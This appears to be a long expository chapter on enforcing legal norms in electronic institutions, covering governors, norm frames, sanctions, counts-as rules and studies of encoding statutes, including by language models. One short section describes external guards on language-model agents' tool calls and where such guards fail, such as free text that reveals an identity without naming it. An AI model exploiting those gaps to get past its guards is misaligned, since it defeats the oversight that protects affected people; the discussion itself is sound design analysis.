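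The designer could instead add an emergency route. Some hospital systems let a physician open a patient's record without consent in an emergency, and the police protocol could similarly have a "threat to life" message that skips the confirmation. But the governor cannot verify that there is a threat to life. It would have to accept the agent's claim and leave somebody to check it afterwards, so only detection and sanctions could enforce the rule against false claims.

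The most persuasive reply is that an institution need not regiment every norm. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a small number of norms and enforce the rest by other means. The best candidates for regimentation are prohibitions whose breach would do irreversible harm and whose conditions the governor can check against its own data. A closed list of recipients meets both tests, but the word "necessary" in section 13a fails the second because the governor can't check it against its data. Aldewereld's objection is convincing against an institution consisting only of fixed procedures, but much less so against one that blocks a few messages and leaves the agents free to send others.

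### Guards on tool calls

This idea has a new use in agents built on language models, which act by making tool calls, or structured requests to other software. To send an email, for example, an agent names the email tool and supplies a recipient, a text and perhaps an attachment. A guard is a program outside the agent that checks each proposed action and can block it, much as a governor checks a message. A guard on a police agent could refuse to send any file to an address outside the closed list of recipients, even if another agent had persuaded the police agent to promise it the file.

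A guard may have much less information than a governor about what has already happened. AMELI's governor tracks the state of the whole scene. A guard that examines each call separately can enforce a list of recipients, but it cannot enforce "confirm before you exchange" unless it also keeps a history. Looking ahead is harder still. For example, a guard might let an agent accept a file on condition that it deletes the file within thirty days, although the agent has no tool for deleting files. Blocking the agent's later actions cannot prevent that breach. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) identifies how and when to restrict agents as a key challenge, and warns that a norm that is enforceable in theory may not be enforceable in practice.

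The content of a tool call can also be hard to check. An email can reveal an informant's identity without naming him. A developer can have a second language model read the text, but that model may misjudge it, so the guard loses the certainty that made blocking attractive. A narrower tool avoids some of this difficulty. If an agent can send only a numbered record to a listed recipient, the guard has two fields to check and no free text to interpret.

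## The case for explicit norms backed by detection and sanctions

A guard can stop an agent from sending a file, but it cannot make an agent on another force's computer delete one. The institution can only find out whether the agent deleted the file, and respond if it did not. The third design treats most norms this way. Computer scientists at Utrecht developed it with the group near Barcelona that built ISLANDER and AMELI. The institution has its own enforcer agents, which respond to violations.

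### What a formula leaves out

Logicians usually write norms in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. In the simplest version, O(delete) means that deletion is obligatory. Such formulas let a designer test whether a set of norms is consistent and whether a given act is lawful. But *From human regulations to regulated software agents' behavior* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2007) argues that an institution needs more. O(delete) does not specify how to find out whether an agent has deleted anything, or what to do if it has not.

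They divide enforcement into detecting that a norm is active, detecting a violation and handling the violation. The first step is needed to avoid false accusations. If the duty to delete a file begins only when a case closes, an institution that checked only for undeleted files would accuse every agent working on an open case. They add that an institution needs enforcement even if it trusts its agents, because an agent may break a norm without detecting that it applied.

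Their solution is the norm frame, a record that joins a norm to the institution's response to a breach. They credit the format to Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004), in *Implementing Norms in Multiagent Systems*. The frame begins with a norm condition, which has the following grammar:

- NORM CONDITION = N(a, S [IF C]), or OBLIGED(a ENFORCE(N(a, S [IF C])))
- N = OBLIGED, PERMITTED or FORBIDDEN
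- S = P, DO A, P TIME D, or DO A TIME D
- TIME = BEFORE or AFTER

Here, a is an agent or role, P a state of affairs, A an action, D a deadline and C a condition. Square brackets mark optional parts. The second form of norm condition obliges an agent to enforce another norm.

A designer must choose whether to regulate an action or a state of affairs. *Constraint rule-based programming of norms for electronic institutions* illustrates the choice with two norms about Tom. One forbids him to smoke, and the other forbids him to cause the air to be polluted. Tom could obey the first and break the second by burning leaves. Similarly, an agent can delete a file without bringing about a state in which no copy exists, because a backup may survive.

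The frame has four more fields:

- The violation condition is a formula, derived from the norm condition, that describes when a breach has occurred.
- The detection mechanism is a set of actions that the platform can use to discover the breach.
- The sanction is a plan for punishing the violator.
- The repairs field contains a plan for undoing the violation.

### A deletion norm, field by field

Take an invented norm: an agent that received personal data for a case must delete them within 30 days of the case closing. Suppose region B sends region A's agent a file on 10 January and the case closes on 1 March. The agent then has until the end of 31 March. A designer could fill in the frame like this:

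| Field | Entry for the deletion norm |
|---|---|
| Norm condition | OBLIGED(receiver, DO delete(file) BEFORE 1 April IF received(file) AND closed(case)) |
| Violation condition | The agent received the file, the case is closed, 1 April has arrived, and the agent did not delete the file before then |
| Detection mechanism | Start a timer when the case closes; when it runs out, search the log for a deletion |
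| Sanction | Deduct 50 credits; refuse the agent's new requests until it has deleted the file |
| Repairs | Order the agent to delete the file within a week; tell region B that the file is overdue |

In practice, the institution would calculate the date from the day the case closed.

The norm is not active on 10 January, because its condition requires a closed case as well as a received file. It becomes active on 1 March. During the next 30 days the agent has an outstanding duty but has not violated the norm. If it deletes the file on 20 March, it has done its duty and the norm stops being active. The norm also stops being active if a prosecutor reopens the case, because the condition no longer holds.

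If the agent still has the file when the timer runs out, the violation condition becomes true. An enforcer agent then deducts the credits, suspends the agent's requests and orders it to delete the file. If the agent obeys on 3 April, it can make requests again, but it does not get its credits back.

A fine alone would leave the file where it was, so the sanction has to be combined with a repair, in this case deletion. If agents only had to delete the file, they would learn that they can safely wait for a reminder.

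Grossi and colleagues identify two kinds of sanction that make sense for software. The institution can limit what the agent can do next, as a fine or a ban does, or it can act on the agent's behalf, for example by paying its bill from a deposit. Prison has no useful equivalent. Lowering an agent's reputation can affect it for longer than a fine, but only if other agents in the institution take reputation into account. A sanction can also compensate a victim. In the deletion example, the 50 credits could go to region B, but they could not go to the citizen described in the overdue file, who has the most to lose but has no account in the institution.

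The suspension in the example is temporary because very high sanctions leave nothing to deter an agent from further violations after the first, as Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre warn in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. If the institution expelled region A's agent permanently on 1 April, the agent would have little reason to delete the file on 3 April.

### Translating the frame into ISLANDER

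An ISLANDER institution can observe only messages, so the designer has to replace each action in the norm with a message. For example, a duty to delete a file becomes a duty to tell the institution that the file has been deleted. An agent can satisfy this new duty with a false report unless the institution has other evidence.

The violation condition then becomes an integrity constraint, a formula that describes a state that should not occur. Its general form is

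(messages sent ∧ further conditions) ⇒ ⊥,

where ⊥ is a mark that the platform adds to its records to register a violation. If D is the deadline, the constraint for the deletion norm is

received ∧ closed ∧ (now ≥ D) ∧ ¬(deletion reported before D) ⇒ ⊥.

"Received", "closed" and "deletion reported" each stand for a particular message, sent in a particular state of a particular scene.

Aldewereld and colleagues provide a table that translates each type of norm into such a constraint. Permissions have no entry because nobody can violate one. For an obligation with a deadline D, the entry registers a violation if the agent sent no suitable message before D. Read literally, this condition is already met on 1 March, when the agent has sent nothing but still has 30 days left. The constraint above therefore includes "now ≥ D" so that the platform waits until D before applying the test.

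The sanction and repairs become dialogical constraints, which oblige enforcer agents to send certain messages in response to a violation. In the example that Aldewereld and colleagues give, an agent smokes where smoking is illegal, and an enforcer must reduce its credit by 50. The fine for late deletion would look similar:

received ∧ closed ∧ (now ≥ D) ∧ ¬(deletion reported before D) ⇒ the enforcer sends "deduct 50 credits" at a time T, where T > D.

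The designer would add further messages for the suspension, the order to delete the file and the notice to region B.

The platform checks the integrity constraints, while the dialogical constraints are part of the enforcers' own programs. In each round, the agents first send messages, which the platform adds to its record of the current state. The platform then applies the constraints to that record and adds any violation marks and duties to enforce. Aldewereld and colleagues propose giving this ability to AMELI's governors.

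However, the smoking example requires the enforcer to act after the violation but sets no deadline. Aldewereld and colleagues themselves observe that nobody can violate an obligation to do something after a certain time unless the designer adds a later deadline. The enforcer could therefore put off the fine forever without breaking a rule. In the deletion example, the designer should require the fine by a set date, such as 2 April.

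### What the violator must do and what the enforcer may do

Aldewereld and colleagues express both the sanction and the repairs as messages that enforcers send. In the deletion example, the most important repair is deleting the file, which only region A's agent can do. An enforcer can order the agent to delete it, but the norm frame has no field that records whether the agent obeyed. In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti criticise earlier designs, from Utrecht and elsewhere, for neglecting what the violator has to do.

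Sanctions can be active or passive. An active sanction is something the violator must do to make up for the violation, such as paying a fine. A passive sanction is something other agents gain the power to do because of the violation, such as lowering the violator's reputation.

Fornara and Colombetti's model treats each active duty as a commitment that a debtor owes to a creditor. When the case closes, the institution would create a pending commitment for region A's agent. The commitment becomes "fulfilled" if the agent deletes the file in time and "violated" if it does not. Two further states track what happens after a violation. Suppose the sanction is to delete the file and pay 50 credits by 8 April. The commitment becomes "extinguished" if the agent does both and "irrecoverable" if it does not. In the police case, an irrecoverable commitment would be a sensible point to involve a human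 officer.

An active sanction can also offer alternatives, such as paying a fine within one month or double the fine within two. Without such alternatives, the institution would have to treat an unpaid fine as a new violation with its own sanction, which the agent might also ignore.

The model also separates the power to punish from the duty to do so. In one example, an auction house sells an item for less than the minimum price it had agreed with the seller. The sale is valid, but the house must pay the seller the difference within 15 days, and the seller may choose to lower the house's reputation. By contrast, if a conference referee misses the deadline for a review, the organisers have a duty to give the paper to another referee.

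This fits legal norms better than the norm frame, since law also distinguishes between what an offender owes and what an official may do. But the model lets a creditor cancel a commitment, which is dangerous when a statute imposes the duty. If region B were the creditor, the two forces could agree that region A should keep a citizen's file after the law required its deletion. Aldewereld wanted an external check because of this kind of private agreement. The creditor would have to be somebody with no interest in keeping the file, such as a data protection authority.

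### Writing norms as rules

The language in *Constraint rule-based programming of norms for electronic institutions* needs neither commitments nor separate enforcer agents. A designer writes rules whose left-hand side lists conditions and whose right-hand side lists changes to the institution's records. A whole norm frame can become one rule:

violation condition ⇝ sanction, repairs.

The records also list the messages that each agent may, must and must not send. One rule accepts an attempted message if the agent has permission and no prohibition applies. Another deletes a prohibited attempt and takes 10 per cent of the sender's credit.

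Another rule fines an agent €20 for missing a deadline. It applies if the agent has an outstanding obligation, the deadline has passed, and the institution has not already punished this breach. The rule moves €20 from the agent's account to the institution's and records the sanction. The platform applies its rules in every round, so without that record the agent would be fined repeatedly for the same breach.

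Rules can also settle conflicts between norms, for which the norm frame has no field. Suppose that on 20 March a court forbids region A to delete the file because it may be evidence. The agent now has a duty to delete the file and a duty to keep it. The designer can write a rule that lets the obligation prevail, or one that flags the conflict for the institution to resolve. Without an extra rule, the prohibition prevails and the institution ignores the agent's attempt to delete the file. That seems the right result here, but the obligation stays in the records, so the €20 rule would fine the agent on 1 April for obeying the court unless the designer had cancelled the obligation.

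The same language can block some acts and punish others. In the hake auction described earlier, a governor stopped agent A from bidding €24 when it had only €20 of credit. The paper contains one rule that forbids such bids and another that punishes them. The second rule fines the bidder 10 per cent of the price and obliges the auctioneer to restart the bidding at 120 per cent of that price. Agent A would lose €2.40, and the auction would restart at €28.80. Agent B, which had done nothing wrong, would have to wait for the price to come down again. Letting agents break a rule can therefore disadvantage other agents even when the institution detects and punishes every violation.

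### Who polices the enforcers?

In an example based on Spanish organ transplants, Grossi and colleagues use three norms where the norm frame has one. A substantive norm forbids the national transplant organisation to use racial data when it allocates organs. A check norm requires an inspecting authority to make random checks every two months. A reaction norm requires a fine for the hospital if anyone has used such data. Unlike the detection field of a norm frame, the check norm makes someone responsible for looking for violations, although the inspectors may neglect that duty.

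The kind of institution depends on how reliably its enforcers check for violations and react to them. If checks and reactions are both certain, an agent will break a norm only when it values the result more than avoiding the penalty. If enforcers always react to the violations they find but are not certain to check, some violations go unpunished. Grossi and colleagues compare this to speeding on a road where the police are not checking.

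They conclude that one level of enforcement norms is enough in software, where the designer can program reliable enforcers. Aldewereld and colleagues offer a backup, an integrity constraint that registers a violation when an enforcer fails to act. Fornara and Colombetti suggest that the system itself should impose the sanction where a violation must never go unpunished. They represent the system as a special agent that makes no decisions of its own and only follows its specification. For other violations, the designer has to decide where to end the chain of enforcers and accept that some failures will go unpunished.

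An enforcer might also have its own interests. In their paper on norm implementation, Grossi and colleagues model this as a game. An agent decides whether to comply with a norm, and an enforcer then decides whether to reward or punish the agent. The enforcer responds correctly if it rewards compliance or punishes a violation. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the agent's payoff first, then the enforcer's.

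| | Enforcer responds incorrectly | Enforcer responds correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates the norm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent complies | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The enforcer gets 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, whatever the agent did, so it always does better by responding correctly. If the agent expects this, it does better by complying. The bottom-right outcome is therefore the only one from which neither would want to depart alone. But somebody has to supply the enforcer's payoff and be able to tell whether its response was correct, so the original problem recurs with the enforcer in the agent's place. The paper also mentions a proposal by Boella and van der Torre to have enforcers control one another, which depends on the enforcers not cooperating.

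The argument that one level is enough assumes that whoever programs the enforcers wants the law enforced. In the police case, the programmer might be a ministry or a group of regional forces whose own agents the enforcers would police. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their assumption could become obsolete if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. Using another company's language model to judge whether a refusal was "necessary" would be very similar.

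### Aldewereld's balance between autonomy and conformity

Storing a norm does not restrain anybody, so an institution that keeps its norms as data must also enforce them. Aldewereld chose monitoring and punishment over fixed procedures because of the autonomy objection discussed earlier. He claims that such active enforcement balances autonomy and conformity well.

The murder plot from the previous section, in which the fixed protocol stopped region A from warning region B, is a good test of this claim. Under Aldewereld's design, A's agent could break the norm that both regions must first confirm what they know and send the warning, which B would receive. An enforcer that mechanically followed its dialogical constraint would then punish the agent, so the designer would need to provide an exception or an appeal to a human.

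Some norms also leave the institution little choice but to rely on sanctions. Fornara and Colombetti point out that the system cannot easily perform an obligatory act on an agent's behalf when the act involves a choice. For example, an auctioneer obliged to announce a lower price may have to decide how much lower. They add that when two institutions govern the same interaction, one cannot void an act that the other has authorised. If a police institution authorised a data transfer, a separate data protection institution could forbid the transfer and respond to it afterwards, but could not block it.

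Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give a less convincing argument for the design. They picture prevention as constraints programmed into an agent's beliefs and goals, so they claim that an institution can prevent unwanted behaviour only if it fully controls the agent. Since visiting agents are black boxes, they conclude that the institution must detect violations and react to them. But a governor can discard an agent's messages without controlling its beliefs. The black-box assumption is a good objection to relying on rules built into each agent, but it does not rule out protocols that admit only lawful moves.

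Aldewereld's balance also depends on the sanctions having some effect, and definitions of norms and constraints cannot show how many agents will care about credits or future access.

### When punishment comes too late

This design works well for late deletion because the institution can still act on 1 April to prevent most of the harm. If nobody has opened the file since the case closed, deleting it on 3 April leaves the citizen almost as well off as deleting it on time.

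One of the example rules in *Constraint rule-based programming of norms for electronic institutions* accepts a message that reveals private information about a third agent, whether or not a norm forbids it, and another rule can then punish the sender. That might be tolerable in a market where the information is a competitor's credit limit, but if the message reveals an informant's name, taking 10 per cent of the sender's credit does nothing to protect that person.

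Fornara and Colombetti distinguish between institutional acts, which take effect because the participants agree that they do, and physical acts. An institution can void a sale, but it cannot restore an object that somebody has destroyed. Disclosure is hard to classify. Disclosing a name looks like an institutional act because an agent does it by sending a message, but its main effect is on what the recipient knows. Even if the institution declared the message void, the recipient would still know the name.

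Where an act is reversible, the institution can allow it and check it later. In the norm implementation paper, Grossi and colleagues give the example of a country that waits three years to check whether people who left for tax purposes have really gone. If someone has returned, the country undoes the consequences of leaving. They suggest that a database could likewise accept an update and reverse it if it conflicted with another. Checking later leaves agents freer than blocking would, and reversal works whether or not they care about a fine.

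A designer can also replace a norm whose violation would be hard to repair. Aldewereld and colleagues consider an auction winner who disconnects without paying. The institution may then be unable to sanction the winner, so their solution is the deposit on entry described earlier. For the deletion norm, the file could similarly be sent encrypted, with the institution holding the key and destroying it at the end of 31 March. An agent that had merely forgotten to delete the file could then no longer read it, though saving a readable copy beforehand would defeat this measure.

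Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues note that in health care, agents can break some norms without harming a patient, while breaking others may endanger one. Yet they also say that choosing between constraining behaviour and reacting to violations is not a normative question, and that designers usually decide it on grounds of efficiency or feasibility. That seems reasonable for late deletion but much less so for disclosing an informant's name, because a designer who leaves that disclosure possible makes the informant bear a risk for other people's convenience. Lawyers and legislators should have a say in that decision.

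## Can a statute be turned into norms a machine can check?

The deletion norm was easy to turn into a violation condition because it contained a number. Legislatures often use words like "appropriate" instead. As with "necessary" in section 13a, somebody has to decide which facts will represent such words. Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can decide this in advance without changing the law.

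### The sceptics' case

Legislators often leave statutes vague on purpose. As Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues acknowledge, an abstract text covers more cases and stays usable for longer.

The best-known example, given by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in 1958, is a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a legal word has "a core of settled meaning" and, around it, "a penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this open texture. No dictionary can settle a case in the penumbra, because the answer depends on what the rule is for. A rule meant to keep the park quiet would allow bicycles, while one meant to protect small children might not.

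This seems to suggest a division of labour, with software deciding the core and judges the penumbra. Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart the same year, gave a reason to doubt that it would work. He imagined citizens who wanted to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, yet hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to keep memorials out. If Fuller was right, a reader needs to know a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear.

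Numerical rules also need interpretation. For a paper covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a car's sensor recorded its speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer separately wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. A police officer stops a speeding driver once, but the programmers had a continuous stream of readings and, Practical Ethics explains, had to decide how to treat a long run of them above the limit. If the sensor takes a reading every second, a minute of speeding could mean one ticket or sixty, a question the legislature never answered because it didn't come up with human officers.

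The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt raises a deeper objection in *Legal Norm*. She argues that openness to several readings protects the people whom the law binds. Someone accused of breaking a rule can reply that the official has misread it, and a court then decides. People in a democracy are therefore free to make new norms through their legislature and to challenge what existing norms mean. Hildebrandt asks who will have these freedoms once norms are embedded in software, and suggests that it might be the developers or the companies that provide the code.

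On this view, a translation can be harmful even if it is a reasonable reading of the statute. It replaces a text that people can argue about with a true-or-false condition before anyone affected has had a chance to speak.

### One interpretation for one institution

Designers of electronic institutions reply that their aim is much narrower than the sceptics suppose. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues accept that earlier legal expert systems ran into open texture when they tried to automate interpretation for every situation. An institution needs only the interpretation that is valid in its own context, which its designers can work out with legal experts. Similarly, the designers of an automatic park gate can decide whether it should open for a bicycle without a general theory of vehicles.

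The designers record such decisions as counts-as rules. The philosopher John Searle gave these rules their usual form, "X counts as Y in context C". Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues use the example of age, which counts as personal data in the context of national hospitals. This rule connects a database field to a term in a statute, so that a norm about personal data also governs the field, but the rule itself does not require anyone to do anything.

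The Utrecht group, in papers such as *Ontological Aspects of the Implementation of Norms in Agent-Based Electronic Institutions* (Grossi, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2006), treats a counts-as rule as a statement about classes of things:

C : X ⊑ Y.

The symbol ⊑ stands for subsumption, which means that everything in class X also belongs to class Y. The context C is a set of permitted ways to interpret the vocabulary, and the statement holds if every X is a Y under all of them. The hospital rule becomes

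national hospitals : age ⊑ personal data.

If a law forbade hospitals to give personal data to insurers, a program that had the law and the counts-as rule could derive that a hospital may not give an insurer a patient's age. The derivation is ordinary logic, which a computer can do reliably, and legal judgement is needed only to write the counts-as rule.

The notation can also express Hart's distinction between core and penumbra. Suppose each city has its own context for the park rule. If every city classifies cars as vehicles, cars belong to the core. If bicycles count as vehicles in one city but not in another, they belong to the penumbra. These differing classifications of bicycles don't contradict each other, because each holds only in its own context.

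This would have helped in the police case, where each region's agent had its own interpretation of section 13a. An institution could replace these with one set of counts-as rules. For example, refusing a request might count as "necessary" if the file would identify an informant. All the forces could read the rule, and none could secretly apply a different one.

Subsumption doesn't allow for exceptions, however. If every truck is a vehicle in the city's context, then so is the truck on the pedestal, and the program will forbid the memorial. Lawyers deal with this by treating a classification as defeasible, meaning that a further fact or rule can override it. Vázquez-Salceda (2005), in *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, a talk on the group's approach, complained that no efficient software existed for logics of this kind. Such software exists now, but a designer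 still has to think of each exception before the program can apply it, and someone drafting a park rule is unlikely to think of war memorials.

### From statute to procedure: organ transplants

The group's main example was a system for allocating donated organs in Spain. The regulation in the example forbids discrimination between potential recipients on the basis of age, race, religion and similar characteristics. A logician can write the part about age as

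F(discriminate(x, y, age)),

where F means "forbidden". The formula is correct but useless to an enforcer agent, because no step in the allocation procedure is called "discriminate". The procedure contains actions such as checking an organ and assigning it to a patient. Discrimination is a way of performing those actions, so an enforcer cannot find it by searching a log for the word.

Vázquez-Salceda lists several ways a norm can be too abstract to check. It may name an abstract action, like discriminating, or use a vague term. It may leave out when something must happen or who must do it, or it may concern something the organisation can't control or verify.

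Vázquez-Salceda, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum developed the OMNI framework (Organizational Model for Normative Institutions) to close this gap in stages. Its top level contains the organisation's values and objectives, in the general language of the law. The middle level contains concrete norms in terms specific to the organisation, and the bottom level the procedures that the software runs. Each level has its own vocabulary, and the designer has to explain how its terms relate to those of the level above.

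The talk shows such a descent for a different norm. Spain's national transplant organisation, the ONT, must ensure that the distribution of organs is "appropriate":

| Level | What the norm requires |
|---|---|
| Abstract | The ONT ensures that distribution is appropriate |
| Concrete | The ONT ensures the organ's quality, and its compatibility with the recipient, before assigning it |
| Procedure | If an agent sends the message "assign" at a certain point in a certain scene, the message "quality ensured" is also required there |

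The designer turns the first row into the second by interpreting an appropriate distribution as one in which the organ is sound and suits the recipient. The change from the second row to the third is mostly engineering, because an institution built with ISLANDER can observe only messages.

Between these two moves, the designer can use a notation called dynamic logic to turn an obligation into a claim about the procedure:

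[assign(organ, recipient)] done(ensure_quality(organ)).

This means that whenever someone assigns an organ, someone has already ensured its quality. The procedure satisfies that part of the concrete norm if this is true of every run.

At the bottom, the violation condition for quality is

uttered(assign) ∧ ¬uttered(quality ensured),

leaving out the labels for the scene and its state. An enforcer agent can now check the norm, but the meaning has changed along the way. The concrete norm requires the quality check to come before the assignment, while the final formula does not mention order. If the platform tests it at the moment of assignment, it works as intended. If the platform tests it at the end of the day, a hospital could send "quality ensured" an hour after assigning the organ and escape detection. The designer can fix this by adding times to the formula, as with the deletion deadline.

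The other change raises a question of law, which an engineer cannot settle. Under this interpretation, an organisation that gave sound and compatible organs only to patients under fifty would be distributing them appropriately. That may be acceptable if the separate rule against discrimination covers this abuse. But a reader who sees only the bottom level might conclude that the software had checked whether the distribution was fair, when it had only checked for a message about the organ.

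The same talk contains a more doubtful interpretation. The law requires a living donor to consent, and the talk expands "consent" into signing a contract, carrying a will or telling the family. Wills and conversations with relatives are ways of agreeing to donation after death, and few surgeons would remove a living person's kidney because he had mentioned donation to a relative. The expansion was only an illustration on a slide, but it shows how easily a plausible list can get into a formal definition.

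Suppose the designers and their lawyers adopt the rule that a choice between two patients counts as discriminating by age if changing only their recorded ages would change the choice. A machine can test this by running the allocation once with the real ages and again with the ages swapped, then comparing the results.

The test catches a program that simply prefers younger patients, but it misses one that ranks patients by how long they are likely to live after the operation, if a doctor has already entered that estimate as a separate figure. Older patients will usually come last, even though the program never reads anyone's age. Some people would call this discrimination, and others a sensible use of a scarce organ. The test could also flag a program that uses age as a rough guide to size when it gives a child's heart to a child. To settle such cases, the designers have to decide what the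 rule against discrimination is for. Hart and Fuller debated a similar question using the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also discuss a norm that bars personal data from the transplant database unless they are strictly relevant to transplants. In their example, the concrete norm allows the database to include age. Keeping age out of the system would not help, so the institution needs one rule that classifies age as relevant enough to store and another that limits how the allocation may use it.

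### Do people encode the same statute alike?

The few experiments so far suggest that legal experts do not usually agree on how to encode a statute, so it matters more who does the work.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compared two groups of four law students in Dhaka. Both groups translated sections of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, which combines obligations and permissions with rules that can have exceptions. The researchers first trained the students in a standard method for breaking a sentence into basic statements, marking what is obligatory or permitted, and arranging the result as "if" and "then".

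While the researchers monitored them, the groups wrote rules that matched 86.7 per cent of the time. When the groups then worked alone on other sections, only 18.05 per cent of their rules matched. Some of these differences were only in wording, so the researchers also matched rules by meaning, which raised the figure for independent work to 37.5 per cent.

An earlier experiment on the same Act used three coders who were native English speakers with experience of encoding legislation. Working alone, they did not produce a single matching rule in the first week. Even after the researchers had tidied the results and looked for equivalents, only 16.85 per cent matched. Before the second week's work, the coders met to agree on a shared list of basic terms, and the tidied figure rose to 38.72 per cent. In one case, the coders differed over an exception for "research or study". One treated the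 phrase as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately, while another split it up.

These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty in some respects. The samples are tiny, and the students in Dhaka were neither qualified lawyers nor native speakers of English. In both experiments, participants working independently agreed least on the "fair dealing" exceptions to copyright, where the wording is especially open. Part of the gap between monitored and independent work may therefore be due to differences in the sections rather than in supervision.

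The high agreement under monitoring is also less reassuring than it looks, because the same researchers trained and monitored both groups, and the students may have learned to read the Act as the researchers did. Teaching everyone one interpretation is a good way to make an institution consistent, but it does not show that the interpretation is correct.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested correctness. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the American bankruptcy code and asked them to build a tool to tell ordinary people how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of work.

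Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it was. The law students did not prevent this. They and the computer scientists approached the statute differently and had no good way to reconcile their approaches, so the code left out some of what the law students knew. The participants did not notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident in what they had built.

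This is a serious problem for the proposal that designers should fix an interpretation "with legal experts". It does not refute the proposal, because a student working on an unfamiliar task is a poor substitute for a transplant lawyer who spends a year with the designers. But having a lawyer on the team is not enough. Somebody with legal training needs to check what the finished software does in particular cases, including cases where nobody has broken a rule, because testing only whether the program catches offenders will not reveal that it also flags everybody else.

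### Language models as translators

Language models could make translation much cheaper. Three papers from 2026 examined what happens when a model writes the formal rules.

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4 four English sentences to translate into a logic of obligations and permissions. The code for three of them ran, and Wiles accepted it at the time, but it encoded the wrong norm:

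- One sentence required people to leave the room if they were blond or not wearing a tie. The code ordered everybody out, including a dark-haired woman in a tie.
- Another required a secretary to write down whatever her manager was obliged to do. The code never checked whether the person was a manager. The model's own comment on a test case said that no duty should arise because Dave was not a manager, but the code imposed one anyway.
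- A third required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have been at a distance of zero.

For the remaining sentence, "Every man is obliged to run", the model produced working code but wrote the classification "man" into the obligation itself. Anyone who later changed the classification would have to edit every rule that used it, a problem that counts-as rules are meant to avoid.

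Wiles used the version of GPT-4 available in January 2024, which is now old. He expects newer models to translate better, and four sentences are too few to tell us much about how often any model fails. His experience as a reviewer is less dated. He was motivated, ran the code and looked at the output, yet he found these three errors only when he prepared the paper for publication. The programs ran without crashing, which made the errors harder to catch, but they would have imposed duties on the wrong people.

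*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) used a newer model and a real statute. PROLEG is a programming language, first developed for Japanese civil law, that separates general rules from their exceptions. The researchers chose Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data. They used one fixed prompt to instruct a customised ChatGPT-5 to find related provisions, combine them into a detailed rule, restate that rule in "if" and "then" form and write a program. Legal experts then reviewed the rules, and PROLEG specialists reviewed the code.

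In the demonstration, a bank has collected personal data with its customers' consent. One customer withdraws consent, but the bank wants to keep using his data for marketing. The program classifies this use as unlawful and displays the chain of rules behind the result, which a lawyer can inspect.

The model recovered much of the Article's structure, but the lawyers found many small changes of meaning. For example, under the GDPR, one factor in deciding whether consent was "freely given" is whether a company made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service did not need. The model turned this factor into a strict rule that such consent is never free. The reviewers objected that the pressure on the customer is a matter of degree and that the provision mentions it as one consideration among others. The sceptics fear this kind of error because an if-then rule has no natural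 place for a factor that only counts in favour of a conclusion.

Another correction is open to dispute. Article 6 permits processing that protects someone's "vital interests", and the model limited these to interests essential for life or physical integrity. The expert reviewers thought this too narrow because private property could also be a vital interest. But recital 46, part of the GDPR's introductory text, describes an interest "essential for the life" of a person, so the model's reading may be the better one. Either way, the reviewers' correction was also an interpretation of the article.

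The paper lists the types of error but not how often they occurred, so it cannot show how much work the reviewers saved or how much they missed. Running the same prompt again produced slightly different sets of related provisions, so an institution would have to save one approved version of the rules and reuse it instead of generating them again.

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, removed the experts from the translation. Their system works as follows:

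1. GPT-5 turns each provision of a law into code that states when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions.
2. A model acting as verifier scores the code for qualities such as logical completeness and valid syntax. The generator then revises it, for up to ten rounds.
3. For each case, the system splits the legal conditions into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. A much smaller model answers "true", "false" or "no evidence".
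4. The code combines the answers and reports a violation if a provision applies and the conduct does not comply with it.

In June 2020, a Korean agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 companies, but it did not publish details of the arrangement until October 2021. A language model reasoning directly from the law found no violation, because the details were public. The law required that people be able to check the details at any time, and the coded version of the law detected the sixteen-month gap.

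Kim and colleagues tested the system on the EU AI Act, the GDPR and Korea's privacy law. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of real violations that a system finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. The last two columns show the scores for the small model reading the law directly and for the best of the other methods that first convert the law into a formal representation.

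| Law | Code-as-Auditor | Small model alone | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 90.7 | 46.0 | 87.6 |
| GDPR | 61.2 | 43.5 | 57.8 |
| Korean privacy law | 55.3 | 29.4 | 43.0 |

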